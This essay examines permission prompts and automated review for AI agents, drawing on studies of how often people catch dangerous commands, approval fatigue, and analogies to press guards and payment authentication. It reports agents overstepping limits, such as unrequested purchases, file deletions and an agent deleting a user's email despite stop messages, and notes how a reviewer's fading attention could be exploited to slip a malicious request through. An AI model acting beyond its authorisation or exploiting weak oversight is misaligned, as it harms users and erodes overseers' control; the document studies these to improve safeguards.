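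The cycling club's secretary could use such a system to check the new membership list before it replaced the old one. If the new list was missing 50 members instead of 12, the secretary could reject it, and the script would have done no harm. The agent wouldn't need to ask about each command, because its changes to the list would still be reversible.

The researchers tested Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects, such as a code-checking tool that also deleted files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it treated the changes as normal, but YoloFS held them back from the real files for the user to review. In one of these, a script copied a program's source code to a new folder and then deleted the original.

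No real users took part in the tests, so the researchers haven't shown that people would have caught those three. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a missing file is much easier to notice in a project that small than in a list of a thousand changes. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed an average of 0.4 user responses, compared with 0.9 for ordinary Claude Code, and completed about the same share of tasks.

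Many other effects can be delayed in a similar way. An email can stay in a drafts folder, a web page can remain unpublished, and a deleted file can go to a recycle bin. A payment of a fixed amount to one supplier is perhaps the agent action most like a single shot, since nothing leaves the account until the bank receives the instruction. *PegasusAI Studio* requires confirmation whenever an agent submits a scientific workflow, but lets it read logs and documentation freely. One workflow may involve many computing jobs, but a scientist can reasonably treat it as a single run and decide whether to start it.

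*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a weaker form of approval for medium-risk actions. The software notifies the user and waits briefly, for example 30 seconds, before making the action final. The action goes ahead unless the user cancels it in that time. This is convenient when the user is at their desk, but it gives no protection while they are asleep.

Holding effects back doesn't work for reading confidential information. An agent that has read a password can't undo the read, so YoloFS has to ask before the agent opens a sensitive file. The same applies when an agent sends data to an outside service for processing. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that prepares a report from a company's records. The agent can process the records on the company's own computers or send a copy to a hosted service. If the software asks for approval only when the finished report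 is ready to send, the hosted service will already have the records. The company would need to count the transfer as a separate action, even though the agent may treat it as just one way of writing the report.

Some tasks also depend on a response from the outside world. An agent negotiating a delivery date has to send its first message before it can know what to write in the second, so it can't prepare the whole exchange and ask for one approval at the end. The user can approve each message or set limits for the negotiation, such as the latest acceptable date, but either way the messages take effect one at a time.

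An approval point also protects the user only if the software does what the person approved, and it can do something different.

Even where these conditions hold, someone has to choose a unit that people can judge. One approval could cover all 912 of the cycling club's reminders, or each Monday's 228 could need a separate one. A single approval is less work, but four would let the secretary cancel the remaining reminders if the club moved the meeting. The software can easily hold the email to the auditor until someone approves it, but the prompt must also show that person what went into the attached invoice file. If the agent copied the invoice rows on Monday and sends the file on Friday, the record of where those rows came from must be kept at least until then.

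## Do people catch the wrong action when asked each time?

Two experiments published in August 2026 bear on the argument's third premise, that a person judges each action before approving it. In one, people stopped about one wrong action in seven, while in the other, people asked to approve every action stopped three in five.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no damage.

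The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode, the company's automated review, blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
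| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a company had used both checks and stopped every command that either one flagged, it would have caught 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone (89.0%) and 76 points more than the person alone.

The testers did especially badly on the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They refused six, but would have refused about 16 (13.6%) if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's. Some of the commands were probably harder for both people and software to recognise as dangerous, and those are where the software most needs a backup.

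A more attentive person, who caught 60% of the 116 commands, would raise the combined rate by more, 6.6 points. The calculation from the table also assumes that people would behave the same with the software in place, but they might read more carefully if they saw far fewer prompts.

The experiment leaves out how often the testers refused harmless commands. Any test of a reviewer needs that number, because a reviewer who refused everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands. There is separate evidence that auto mode rarely blocks harmless actions, but no matching figure for the testers. Anthropic also doesn't say who chose the dangerous commands. If its own staff did, they may have picked the kinds of danger that its classifier already recognises well. In the company's earlier test on 52 real cases of overreach, auto mode missed 17%, compared with 11% here.

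It is also unclear how much the testers knew about shell commands. They are described as professional testers in the article but as paid developers in the caption on Anthropic's chart, as the software developer Simon Willison quoted it on his weblog the next day. Willison accepted that constant prompts lead to careless approval, but pointed out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

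### An assistant's day

Yan tested 113 US residents who worked outside the software industry and probably couldn't read a shell command. They supervised a simulated assistant for one day of email, travel and errands. The day consisted of 18 scripted actions, 11 of which the user's requests required, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the requests, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Each participant worked under one of three permission designs.

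| Permission design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10 | 53.9% |
| Rules written by the user | 35 | 10.9 on average | 39.6% |

The people who approved every action completed 94.1% of the required actions, so they weren't just refusing everything. But neither of the other two designs worked as its name suggests, so this is weaker evidence for per-action authorisation than it first appears.

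The automated reviewer, a language model, could only allow each action or refer it to the participant. It referred all seven overreach actions and three of the eleven required ones, and allowed the other eight. The 53.9% therefore measures how well people answered the same seven requests that the first group saw. With groups this small, a gap of under six points could easily be due to chance. If the software had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but it would also have blocked three required actions and left the user without a ride to the airport.

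The people who wrote rules mostly declined to decide anything in advance. Each chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Of the 140 rules, 114 said "ask". The group's seven overreach actions per person came to 245 in total, and they turned out as follows:

| What the rule said | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked |
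|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran (90%). The low blocking rate is therefore mainly a failure of human approval, and the study is a weak test of firm standing rules. Rules blocked 31 of the 46 overreach actions they decided (67%), while participants blocked 66 of the 199 they decided at the time (33%). That comparison is biased against prompts, because people who chose "never" were probably already more cautious. "Never" rules also blocked 11 required actions.

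Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so a rule of "never" would have stopped them without interfering with the task. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule, though participants had no way to know when setting it that both actions would be overreach. People also changed their minds. In 56 cases, a participant had said beforehand that the assistant should never do something, but their rule for it was "ask". In 24 of those cases, they approved the action when the assistant asked.

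When prompted, the group with rules approved 66.8% of overreach requests, compared with 40.3% in the group that answered every prompt. The first group's prompts excluded cases that a firm rule had already settled, but this doesn't explain the gap. Even with those cases included, 60.4% of the overreach in that group ran. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test this.

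Assignment to the groups wasn't fully random either. After the initial recruitment, Yan recruited more people for the rules group alone to bring it closer to the size of the others. The extra recruits don't seem to have caused the result, because among the 94 people who were randomly assigned, those with rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action, a slightly larger gap than in the full sample.

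Not every approval was a mistake. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even if the participant would have welcomed it. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would consider helpful. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of the overreach. The testers who approved a clearly dangerous command, by contrast, did make a mistake.

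### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in almost every respect that could affect a person's attention.

| | Anthropic | Yan |
|---|---|---|
| How common wrong actions were | One in each session | Seven in 18 |
| What participants thought they were doing | Taking part in a coding study | Supervising a new assistant |
| What was at risk | A test environment | An imaginary user's money, files and privacy |
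| How the prompt described the action | The command itself | A sentence in plain language |
| Number of prompts | More than 50 for some people | 18 at most |

Yan's participants had good reason to look for overreach. They were told that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted. Before that, they had answered eight questions about what an assistant should do without asking, and five of the eight described something the user hadn't requested, such as reading private messages. Having just considered that possibility, they were well prepared to notice it ten minutes later, while the testers had no such hint.

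The testers also had less reason to care. Nothing in the study's environment mattered, and they could reasonably assume that. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% of the practitioners surveyed said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A developer protecting three months of their own unsaved work might be far more careful than the testers behind the 13.6% figure.

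Anthropic's staff do sometimes stop an agent that goes too far. The 52 real cases in its earlier test came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so people caught some of these actions unaided. The cases can't show how often employees catch such actions, because they leave out any that nobody noticed, but they do suggest that people working on their own projects provide more protection than the testers did.

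Yan's participants lost nothing by approving a bad action either. But the prompts referred to "your" messages and "your" bank transactions, which are easy to care about even in a simulation. They also stated the consequence directly and hid the tool's technical name behind an icon. A shell command is harder to understand than "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", because the reader has to work out what it will do and may not know how.

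Skill makes a difference when people have to work out for themselves whether something is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew at least basic Python completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. Beginners found and fixed 16.7% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and reviewing finished code isn't the same as approving a command. Still, the pattern fits the idea that people miss what they can't interpret.

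More detail doesn't always help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. When a long display listed the agent's steps and summaries, they missed small errors that had large effects. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study did better with fuller prompts, but those prompts added the user's instructions and the relevant history.

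### Rare events

Wrong actions were common in one experiment and rare in the other, and psychologists have studied the effect of that difference for two decades. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original finding, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and the effect is hard to reduce.

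Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse decisions of this kind, separates two reasons for missing something. Sensitivity is how well a person can distinguish wrong actions from right ones. The criterion is how much evidence they want before they refuse. If H is the share of wrong actions a person refuses and F is the share of legitimate actions they refuse, sensitivity is:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

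Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The people in Yan's study who were asked to approve every action caught 59.6% of the wrong actions (H) and refused about 5.9% of the legitimate ones (F), which gives d′ ≈ 0.24 + 1.56 = 1.80. If the same people became more reluctant to refuse and turned down only 1% of legitimate actions, with the same sensitivity, z(H) would be 1.80 − 2.33 = −0.53. They would then catch only about 30% of the wrong actions, half as many as before.

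Rarity seems to affect people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to detect one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that no target was there, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. Professionals didn't reliably differ from novices.

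The true effect may be smaller than that average. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and this may have been because researchers published striking results and left others unpublished. The shift was also larger when people learned after each decision whether they had been right, which reminded them how rarely targets appeared. People supervising an agent rarely get that feedback, but they do see that nothing bad followed their last hundred approvals, and they could likewise conclude that wrong actions are rare.

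There is also evidence that people stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded, in the words of their title, that "low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering." If so, a prompt that holds attention might help more than teaching people about the dangers of shell commands.

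An email experiment comes closer to judging a request than looking for a shape on a screen does. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people a simulated clerical job with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. An attack was significantly more likely to succeed when only 1% of the emails were attacks. The researchers describe a "prevalence paradox" in which people become worse at catching attacks as software removes more of them.

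Whether automated review creates that paradox for agents depends on which actions it decides without the person. Wrong actions become rarer among the prompts if it blocks most of the dangerous ones and a person checks everything else, but more common if it approves the routine ones and refers the doubtful ones. In Yan's experiment, the second approach raised their share from seven prompts in 18 to seven in ten. People didn't block more of the wrong actions as a result, but both shares are far above the rates at which researchers usually find the effect.

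Rarity probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the experiments. In the original visual search study, people missed 30% of the targets when only 1% of images contained one, while Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Unlike the search participants, who knew what they were looking for, the testers apparently didn't know to look for anything.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person answers many permission prompts. The best measurement comes from the same 1,053 testers, who refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change.

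Each tester met only one dangerous command, so those figures compare testers who met it early with testers who met it late, rather than tracking the same people as they tired. If the vendor chose the moment at random, the comparison is fair. But the people who got through more than 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start, in which case part of the fall reflects that difference rather than the effect of the prompts.

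Even near the start of a session, when the testers had answered few prompts, 83% approved the dangerous command. The initial 17% catch rate matters as much as the later fall, because fatigue that builds up during a session can't explain it. The testers may have brought the habit of approving from other software, failed to understand the command, or thought it harmless in a test environment. Fewer prompts might weaken the habit but would do little about the other two possibilities.

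This is a problem for a common argument against asking every time. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose reliability falls as prompts accumulate. After ℓ prompts, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer who can handle 25 prompts before tiring (C = 25) catches every dangerous action up to the 25th prompt, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. In the simulation, more oversight made the system less safe. When the software referred all 125 actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it referred only 64% of actions. An attacker could exploit the reviewer's decline by hiding one malicious request among many harmless ones.

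Turan states that the shape of the curve is an assumption and calls for a study that fits it to real people. The experiment with the testers provides two rough points, both far below the curve. The simulated reviewer starts at 100%, so asking less often could prevent a large decline. It would help a reviewer who starts at 17% and ends at 5% much less, because they would miss five dangerous commands in six even without fatigue.

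Attention can also fade much faster than people usually mean by "fatigue." Dissanayake and colleagues included tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed its checks. When a task with a hidden defect came immediately after such a failure, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. One correct task may have been enough to make participants less careful again, but only six people contributed those 11 cases. Overall, participants did no better on hidden defects after a visible failure than before one.

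The participants couldn't tell when they were being careless. They failed to fix 43 hidden defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. The time they spent was a better guide to whether they had dealt with the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they had and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they hadn't, although some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the code after they found the problem.

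People report more care in surveys than the experiment with the testers found. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, and 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee, who reads each request before deciding, said, "This really is exhausting." Another 20.6% of respondents admitted they approve by default.

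*From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one kind of action without close review. They were most likely to do so for internet access and connected services (36%) and least likely for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%). Being careful in general didn't seem to help much, since 61% of developers who carefully review most of the code their agents write still often approve some kind of action without close review.

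Knowing about the danger apparently didn't make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear more bad news and approve more requests. Developers who inspect the exact changes in the code were more careful with several risky kinds of action, perhaps because they are used to having something specific to check.

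### Approvals in everyday use

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts as a sign that many users click without reading. In March 2026, Anthropic had put the rate at 93%. Neither number can show how well people review, because almost all prompts are harmless. If p is the share of prompts that are wrong, and H and F are again the shares of wrong and legitimate actions that people refuse, the approval rate is:

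A = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H)

Suppose that one prompt in a thousand is wrong and that users judge as well as the people in Yan's study who were asked to approve every action. They would stop about 60% of the wrong actions and approve about 94% of all prompts (0.999 × 0.941 + 0.001 × 0.404). If they stopped none of the wrong actions, they would still approve about 94%. Because wrong actions are so rare, catching them barely changes the approval rate, so careful and careless users would both have a high one.

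The 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't establish whether people catch dangerous actions either, because a user may reject a safe plan simply to get a different design. Sending a plan back is also easy before any work has started.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. The users had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant at least the equivalent of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other level of severity.

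These rates are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. In an invented example, each mode has 100,000 sessions, 24 of which contain serious harm. If the safety system flags 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 24/381 = 6.3% and 24/1,000 = 2.4%. The whole difference comes from the system flagging more harmless sessions in auto mode. The published figures don't include the total number of sessions in each mode, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

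Users also chose their own mode, and auto mode wasn't yet the default. In March, Anthropic had told people that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Anyone who followed that advice kept their riskiest work in manual mode, so mistakes there were more likely to be serious. This may have made manual approval look worse.

In some of the manual sessions, the harmful action may have run without anyone seeing it first, because it matched one of the broad saved rules that auto mode suspends. Such an action counts against manual approval even though no one was asked to approve it. Part of the 6.3% could therefore be evidence against careless saved rules rather than against manual approval.

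Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published both the experiment and the field data in the article that announced auto mode as the new default, so it probably chose comparisons that favour the change. But an outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for small flaws to explain. Anthropic has also published less flattering findings. In March it wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The experiment can't establish how many users do that, because it measured strangers in a test environment.

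### A decisive experiment

The simplest useful study would swap the rates of wrong actions in the two experiments. Researchers could show people Yan's plainly worded actions with one wrong action in 100, and the dangerous commands with seven in 18. If people missed most of the lounge passes and caught most of the commands, rarity would be the main cause. If they still missed the commands, the wording or the participants' knowledge would be a more likely cause. Varying what participants expect and whose files are at risk would separate the effects of those factors too.

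A comparison of complete permission systems would need real work. Developers would use agents on their own projects for several weeks, with random assignment to one of four arrangements:

1. A person approves every action.
2. Firm rules allow or deny every action, with no "ask" option.
3. Automated review decides every action.
4. Automated review decides routine actions, and a person approves the consequential ones.

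The software would occasionally insert a harmful action and intercept it before it took effect. Some of these actions should be ones that nobody would think to write a rule against, like the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because otherwise the test would unfairly favor firm rules. Others should be cumulative violations, which look harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened earlier. Researchers would count the harmful actions each arrangement stopped and the legitimate ones it blocked, and measure the time it took. They would also have to publish the inserted actions, and preferably would not sell agents themselves.

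Such a study would have to be large to keep harmful requests realistically rare. Distinguishing a catch rate of 15% from one of 25%, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 250 harmful requests per group. If one prompt in 500 is harmful, each group needs 125,000 prompts. If each person answered 50 a day, 125 people would need 20 working days, and each would see only two harmful requests. The group in which a person approves only consequential actions would see far fewer prompts, so it would have to be larger or run for longer.

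Participants would also have to know that some requests were tests, since few people would agree to have their own projects apparently attacked without warning. That knowledge could make them more careful. Caruso and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback after each answer, made people more willing to report rare targets afterwards. Planted requests could therefore increase the vigilance they were meant to measure. Researchers could estimate this effect by planting requests at different rates in different groups. If people caught more wrong actions when tests were frequent, a company could keep running the tests after the study ended.

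## How factory presses and bank payments combine both methods

US rules for factory presses and European rules for bank payments both require a separate human input for some operations but not for others. They show when one input per cycle is worth requiring and what protections people need when it isn't required.

### One stroke at a time

A mechanical power press shapes metal between two tools called dies. One die sits on a fixed bed, and each stroke of a heavy slide brings the other down onto it and lifts it again. An operator who loads parts by hand reaches between the dies before every stroke, so a mistimed stroke can crush their fingers.

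Antirepeat is the press's counterpart to a disconnector. It prevents another stroke until the operator releases all the controls that start the press, according to *Press Definitions*, a glossary from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. The federal rule, eCFR's *Mechanical power presses*, requires antirepeat where the operator starts each stroke by pressing two buttons at once, one with each hand.

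The two buttons make this input more informative than a trigger pull. An operator with a hand on each button can't have either hand between the dies, so the input shows that the operator's hands are out of danger even if the operator is daydreaming. If several people work at one press, each has a pair of buttons, and the press moves only if everyone pushes both buttons at once.

A click on "allow" shows only that somebody clicked. A designer could make approval work more like the press by asking the user to type a payment's amount before approving it. The user could still copy the number without thinking, but they would at least have looked at it.

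The rule also requires hand controls to resist accidental operation and foot pedals to have covers that keep a falling object or a careless step from starting the press. A permission prompt lacks this protection if it appears while the user is typing and treats the next press of the return key as approval.

### Continuous running

The same rule lets a press run without a new input for each stroke. A selector on the press has the settings "Off", "Inch", "Single Stroke" and, on some presses, "Continuous". In continuous mode, one stroke follows another without a stop.

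To start such a run, the operator must take a separate action or decision in addition to turning the selector to "Continuous" before the start control will produce continuous strokes. The employer must also be able to supervise the use of this mode. An equivalent agent would show the task and its limits after the user picks an automatic mode, then ask whether to begin. The user would make one careful decision about the whole run, and someone else could control who may make it.

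A press also needs a red stop control that overrides all the others. A brief push releases the clutch, which connects the motor's flywheel to the slide, and applies the brake. The press then stays stopped until someone starts it again in the usual way. Summer Yue's messages telling her agent to stop had no such priority, because they went to the same model that was deleting her email.

The rule also requires a guard or another protective device on every press operation, unless the opening between the dies is a quarter of an inch or less. A guard must keep hands out from every direction, and the operator must not be able to remove it easily. On a press that feeds itself, nobody needs to reach in. Oregon OSHA's *Machine guarding* (2013) notes that the feeding equipment can also block access to the dies.

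Running a press continuously is acceptable when a guard keeps hands out, even though each stroke is as forceful as before. For an agent, the equivalent of the guard is a sandbox or a deny rule. A company that turns off permission prompts without adding either is like a factory that stops requiring a separate input for each stroke but doesn't install a guard.

Some presses have a light curtain, which stops the slide if a hand breaks a beam of light. Except under a special set of requirements, the curtain may stop a stroke but not start one, so a clear space between the dies isn't enough to start the press. If the curtain fails, the press must still be able to stop normally but must not begin another stroke until someone fixes the fault. An automated reviewer of agent actions has a broader role, because its approval is enough to let an action run. But the rule about failure is easy to apply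 here too, and if the reviewer crashes, the next action should wait.

Extra safeguards don't always improve safety. Oregon OSHA recounts that federal regulators once wanted to bar operators from ever putting a hand between the dies, but dropped that requirement in 1974, partly because backup guards had not made presses significantly safer. One good guard was enough for most operations if the employer installed and maintained it properly and supervised its use. Asking a person to approve an agent's action that a sandbox already contains may likewise add little safety.

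### When the operator lets go

Some two-hand controls also stop the press partway through a stroke if the operator takes either hand off its button while the dies are closing. This works only with a clutch that can disengage at any point. Older designs have a clutch that must complete a full turn once it engages, so their buttons can start a stroke but not interrupt it. OSHA calls the type that can stop a stroke a two-hand control and the type that can only start one a two-hand trip.

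| Arrangement | If the person keeps holding the control | If the person lets go |
|---|---|---|
| Press with a two-hand control | One stroke | The slide stops if the dies are still closing |
| Press with a two-hand trip | One stroke | The stroke finishes |
| Press in continuous mode | Stroke after stroke | Strokes continue until someone stops the press |
| Automatic gun | Shot after shot | Firing stops |
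| Agent with a saved permission | There is nothing to hold | Actions continue until the task or the permission ends |

With a two-hand control, the operator authorizes one stroke, and only for as long as they hold the buttons. An automatic gun's trigger must also be held, but it doesn't limit the number of shots. The closest press equivalent is the "Inch" setting, which moves the slide for as long as someone holds the control, through any number of strokes. OSHA says this setting is for installing and adjusting dies, not for production.

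A saved permission has neither limit unless its author adds them. Software could imitate the held button by pausing the agent whenever the user closes the window or fails to answer a short check that appears every ten minutes. This would protect someone who forgot that an agent was running, but it would also rule out overnight work. A user could also answer the check without looking at what the agent has done.

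Stopping halfway can also do harm. If an agent is stopped after charging a customer but before recording the order, someone has to correct the records or refund the charge. On a press, operators must release all the hand controls before an interrupted stroke can resume. An interrupted agent should also need fresh approval to resume, given only after someone has checked which steps it completed.

### Sixty more actions

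Letting go of a button protects the operator only if the slide stops before their hand can reach it. The federal rule therefore sets a minimum distance between the buttons and the dies:

minimum distance = 63 inches per second × stopping time

The rule assumes that a hand moves at 63 inches per second. If a press takes 0.25 seconds to stop, the buttons must be more than 63 × 0.25 = 15.75 inches away. If brake wear lengthens the stopping time to 0.30 seconds, that distance grows to 18.9 inches, and buttons at 16 inches are no longer safe. Where operators put their hands between the dies, the rule requires a monitor that checks the brake on every stroke and blocks the next stroke if the press has become too slow to stop.

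If a press can't stop midway, the rule bases the buttons' distance from the dies on the longest time the dies can take to close after the operator starts the stroke. For the simplest full-turn clutch, this is the time the crankshaft takes to turn one and a half times. At one turn per second, the buttons must be more than 63 × 1.5 = 94.5 inches from the dies, six times as far as in the first example.

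The same reasoning applies to stopping an agent, with actions in place of inches:

further actions = actions per second × seconds needed to stop

An agent that takes two actions per second and needs 30 seconds to stop will take 60 more actions in that time. If the user first takes five minutes to notice the problem, the agent will take another 600 actions before those 60. A press doesn't have to wait for someone to notice a problem, because it begins stopping automatically when the operator lifts a hand off the button.

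The company can slow the agent down or make it quicker to stop. It can also delay the effects of the agent's actions, for example by holding outgoing email for ten minutes so that a user who stops the agent within that time can cancel every message. Limiting a permission to 20 actions caps the damage however slowly anyone reacts. Whichever method the company uses, it should test the stop command before relying on it.

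### Payments tied to an amount and a payee

European payment law requires approval and ties it to a specific payment. EUR-Lex's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the detailed rules for strong customer authentication, in which a bank checks a payer's identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone. For an online payment, the authentication applies to the amount and payee the payer specified. Someone who approves €50 for a bookshop has not approved €500, or €50 for anybody else. UT Austin's approval gate works on the same principle.

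The regulation makes an exception for recurring payments. According to the UK's copy of the article, *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, the bank must authenticate the payer when they create, change or first start a series of payments "with the same amount and with the same payee". It may skip authentication for the later payments. A customer can approve a €12 monthly subscription once, but has to authenticate again to change it to €15. The exception doesn't cover a gas bill that varies each month.

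These rules are still in force, but a replacement is close. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to none. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, notes that Parliament still has to vote on the text, so it was not yet law at the start of November. The law firm PwC Legal says the regulation will apply directly in every member state once it is in force.

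The exception for recurring payments is a very narrow standing permission, because each later payment repeats one that the payer has already seen and approved. Most permissions for agents cover actions that nobody has seen. An agent that shops for flights, for example, will choose a different airline and price each time, so the exception does not cover its purchases.

Lawyers don't yet agree on what should count as approval in such cases. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, expects more disputes over whether the user authorised the particular payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* reports that the UK government asked in July 2026 whether its rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change for payments by agents.

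A user can limit how much an agent spends instead of approving each payment. Freshfields (2026) describes "AI wallets" that the user fills in advance and the agent can spend from without asking. If the wallet holds €200, the agent can spend no more than that, however many payments it makes. Like a guard on a press, this cap works even when nobody is watching, though the user could lose more than €200 if a purchase commits them to further payments.

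Tying approval to an amount and a payee doesn't guarantee that the payer judges well either. Osborne Clarke notes that fraudsters increasingly manipulate people into making payments themselves instead of attacking the authentication. The payer then gives the bank a valid approval for the exact amount and payee, despite having been deceived about both.

### When asking is worth the cost

Both sets of rules require a new input where a mistake in that particular cycle could be serious and the input helps prevent it. For agents, a simple calculation can express the same idea. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, d the chance that the person catches it if asked, L the loss if it goes ahead, and c the cost of asking. Without a prompt, the expected loss is p × L. With a prompt, it falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but the user also pays c. Asking is worthwhile when:

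p × d × L > c

We assume that one action in a thousand is wrong, so p = 0.001. For d, we use the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. For c, we use the 16.3 seconds that volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study needed to answer a conventional prompt, which cost $0.27 at $60 an hour.

If a wrong action would cost $10,000, asking saves an average of 0.001 × 0.136 × $10,000 = $1.36, about five times what it costs to ask. Asking saves only about $0.01 if the wrong action would cost $100, which is less than it costs to ask. Asking breaks even when a wrong action would cost about $1,990.

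That threshold depends heavily on how well people review:

| Chance that the person catches a wrong action | Smallest loss worth asking about |
|---|---|
| 5% (Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts) | $5,400 |
| 13.6% (all of Anthropic's testers) | About $1,990 |
| 17% (the testers early in a session) | About $1,590 |
| 59.6% (Yan's participants who approved every action) | About $450 |

If people become less careful as prompts accumulate, each prompt also makes later ones less useful. An action that could lose $3,000 is worth asking about early in a session but not after 50 other prompts. Applying the test to each action separately would therefore produce too many prompts. It is better to ask about fewer actions, starting with those where p × L is largest.

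A better prompt can be worth the extra time. People took 33.2 seconds to answer Hossain and colleagues' fullest prompt, which costs $0.55 at the same wage, but they refused 75.8% of unsafe requests instead of 45%. If one request in a thousand is unsafe, the extra $0.28 per request is worth spending when approving an unsafe one would lose more than about $910. That threshold would be higher if people catch a smaller share of unsafe requests when such requests are rare, as they may.

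The $0.27 is also too low for many situations because it covers only the time spent deciding. If the interruption takes another five minutes of the user's concentration, c rises to $5.27 and the threshold to almost $39,000. At night, c also includes the cost of hours of waiting. People also refuse some actions they should have allowed. If they do so with probability F, and each such refusal costs K, the right-hand side becomes c + (1 − p) × F × K. If F is the 5.9% that Yan's participants refused and K is $5, this adds about $0.29 and roughly doubles the cost of asking.

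Automated review raises the loss at which human approval becomes worthwhile, because it leaves fewer wrong actions for a person to catch. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If one action in a thousand is wrong to begin with, that miss rate leaves about one wrong action in every 9,000. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 (5.2%), and at that rate asking about every action that auto mode allows would be worthwhile only for losses above about $47,000. A more careful person who caught 60% of the 116 would lower the threshold to about $4,100, which is still far above the $450 for a similar catch rate without auto mode.

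Small losses can also add up. Suppose an agent has misunderstood whom to refund and is about to pay $100 to each of 60 wrong customers. No single payment passes the test, but together they would lose $6,000, so one question about the whole batch is worth asking. A press operator similarly makes one decision for many strokes when starting a continuous run.

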